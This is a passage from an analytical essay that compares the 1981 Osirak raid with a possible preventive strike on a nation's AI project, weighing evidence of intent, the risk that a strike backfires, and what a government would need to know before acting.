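In 1981 nobody could find Begin's sentence in the newspaper he cited. Here the conclusion would be wrong even though every quotation was authentic, so the analyst has to check the definition of "SI" as well as the source. That definition may also change. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to use "SI" only for advanced language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. If he is right, the term will have different meanings in an agency's report and a congressional bill.

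The government has made other statements that a rival should take more seriously. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science, with an order that described the country as being in a "race for global technology dominance" (reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the Energy Department's tasks, which include linking national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a single platform for AI experiments. Private construction is far larger. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP.

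This evidence is much stronger on capability. It shows that the United States is serious about leading in AI and is acquiring the means to do so. It is weaker on the target, because governments also talk of "dominance" when they mean sales, jobs and scientific prestige. The Carnegie paper overstates when it says that companies and governments worldwide are pouring money into data centers with "a single goal," building transformative AI. Amazon's customers in the Gulf were using its data centers for many other purposes. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a channel for talks on AI, so a rival could hardly say that diplomacy had failed.

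*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) explains why spending is better evidence than speech. Rivals can learn from a costly signal, such as mobilizing troops, because a government that did not mean it would be less willing to bear the cost. The paper examines how the United States could reassure its rivals, but the same reasoning applies to evidence of ambition. However, spending alone is not enough to distinguish a company that wants customers from a state that wants to dominate its enemies, because both would buy the same chips.

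It is also unclear whose ambition the spending reflects. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Several American developers explicitly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and their statements are more relevant to superintelligence than Trump's order is. But the developers do not command the armed forces. Patell and Guest note that a rival may ignore this difference between the companies and the government. They cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that found Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

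A government's aims can change with its leaders, or when overwhelming power comes within reach, so even a perfect account of what the US government wants in 2026 would not establish what it would do with superintelligence later. This makes reassuring promises less credible, but it also weakens an attacker's claim to know how the target would behave.

### Whether a strike would backfire

The raid probably hastened a covert Iraqi program, though a slow one. Bombing an AI project could similarly turn an open commercial effort into a secret state one.

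There is a good argument that an attack on a country's AI chips would speed up its leading AI project. The attack would give the government both a motive and public support for taking control of the remaining chips. Suppose that the leading laboratory has a fifth of the country's AI computing power and an attack destroys half of the total, spread evenly. If the government then gave that laboratory everything left, it would have two and a half times what it had before. The rest of the economy would lose its AI computing power, but a frightened government might accept that. An AI laboratory could also go on using its existing methods and models, whereas Iraq had to turn to a harder technical route when it failed to replace Osirak.

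Governments can already intervene heavily in AI companies. According to Dawn, by early April 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic, a leading American developer, a supply chain risk after it refused to lift its restrictions on military use. Balents writes that in June Washington ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, which briefly took them offline worldwide. These episodes make a state takeover after an attack easier to imagine. But they happened without any attack on American data centers, so a government might tighten its control anyway, just as Saddam might have started a secret program even if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

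The Gulf strikes offer some evidence of how targets respond to an attack. The Emirates are considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In the United States, the American Security Project wants Congress to designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure, set federal security standards and encourage companies to build spare capacity. Balents recommends applying the design of the Pentagon's dispersed cloud services to AI data centers. So far the strikes have encouraged people to harden and spread their computers, as Iraq did with its factories. Everyone involved is discussing this in public, and there is no sign that the strikes have produced a secret AI program.

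The argument that a strike on an AI project would not backfire rests on how hard it is to replace chips and secure electricity. Iraq could build much of its enrichment equipment itself, but no government could quietly build a substitute for TSMC in a few years. A country that lost its best chips would need to import more, and outsiders could use customs records to help count them. It would also need a great deal of power, which is scarce even for open projects. The American Security Project reports that as of May 2026 about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill.

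This argument is stronger for the location of an AI project than for its purpose, which is easier to hide. After an attack, a government could leave its data centers in plain view but stop publishing results, withdraw its best models from sale and forbid staff to speak to foreigners. Rivals would still know roughly how many chips it had but would lose most of their insight into how it was using them. They can learn a good deal about that now because companies advertise their models and sell access to them. Osirak's French technicians gave outsiders a similar view of Iraq's work, and the raid removed their reason to be there.

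Confidence in detecting hidden AI sites may also be too high. In the 1980s, Western intelligence agencies were just as confident that they would detect electromagnetic uranium separation, and they missed Iraq's program. Satellite coverage is much better now, but a government could place AI chips among the thousands of ordinary data centers that already draw power.

A strike would very probably make the target more determined and more secretive. Whether it would also bring superintelligence closer depends on the country. The United States has the money and access to chips to rebuild quickly, so an attack that spared most of its sites might well leave its leading project stronger within a year. China would find this harder because of export controls and its weaker domestic chips, although it too could concentrate its remaining resources. Nobody has attacked a leading AI project, so these judgments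 rest on reasoning about incentives and have less evidence behind them than the estimates for Iraq.

### The evidence a careful government would need

Patell and Guest name three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give one country a decisive and lasting advantage, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. They see these doubts as reason to hope that reassurance could work. A government considering a preventive strike would have to resolve all three. If it gave each claim an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Begin might have acted on those odds, but Iraq, unlike the United States, had no nuclear weapons.

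Statements bear mainly on the last doubt. To avoid an error like the misquotation of 1981, the government should obtain the full text in its original language, establish who said it and with what authority, and find out how the speaker defines the important terms. People with no stake in the answer should do this work. American researchers needed less than a week to check the quotation Begin used, and his government could have checked it before the raid.

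To judge the state of an AI project, a government considering a strike would need physical signs that ordinary business does not explain. Iraq's purchase of far more yellowcake than its research could explain was such a sign. An AI company might give similar signs by taking a large share of its chips away from paying customers, withdrawing its best model from sale and moving its research behind military guards. Each step has an innocent explanation. A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, and it may want guards because it fears thieves. But an innocent explanation would be much less plausible if the company took all these steps together, with government money and officers in the chain of command.

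That would still not reveal a plan. Even Saddam's private remarks, in the passages published so far, did not connect Osirak to the weapon he wanted. For an AI project, a careful government would look for orders, budgets or military plans that connect the system itself to an intended use against the rival. If it had such material, it should let some allies examine it. Begin cited secret intelligence but would not identify its source, so other governments could not judge it.

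A case for striking an AI project would need an estimate with stated assumptions, because the estimates of Osirak's plutonium differed mostly in what they assumed. It would have to specify how many chips the project can use, how much research its systems already do without people, and how long the remaining steps might take. Analysts who doubt the danger should produce their own figures. If ministers are told that this is the last chance to act, they should ask what becomes impossible afterward. In 1981, waiting would have ruled out an attack that released no radiation, which was a narrower loss than Begin described.

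Finally, the government would need to know what would remain after the strike and what the other side would do with it, which Begin's five reasons did not cover. For an AI project, it would have to locate copies of the models, spare chips and the people who could start again. Intelligence agencies can count chips more easily than they can find copies of a file. The government would then have to compare the delay a strike would likely cause with what it could gain by restricting chip sales or negotiating.
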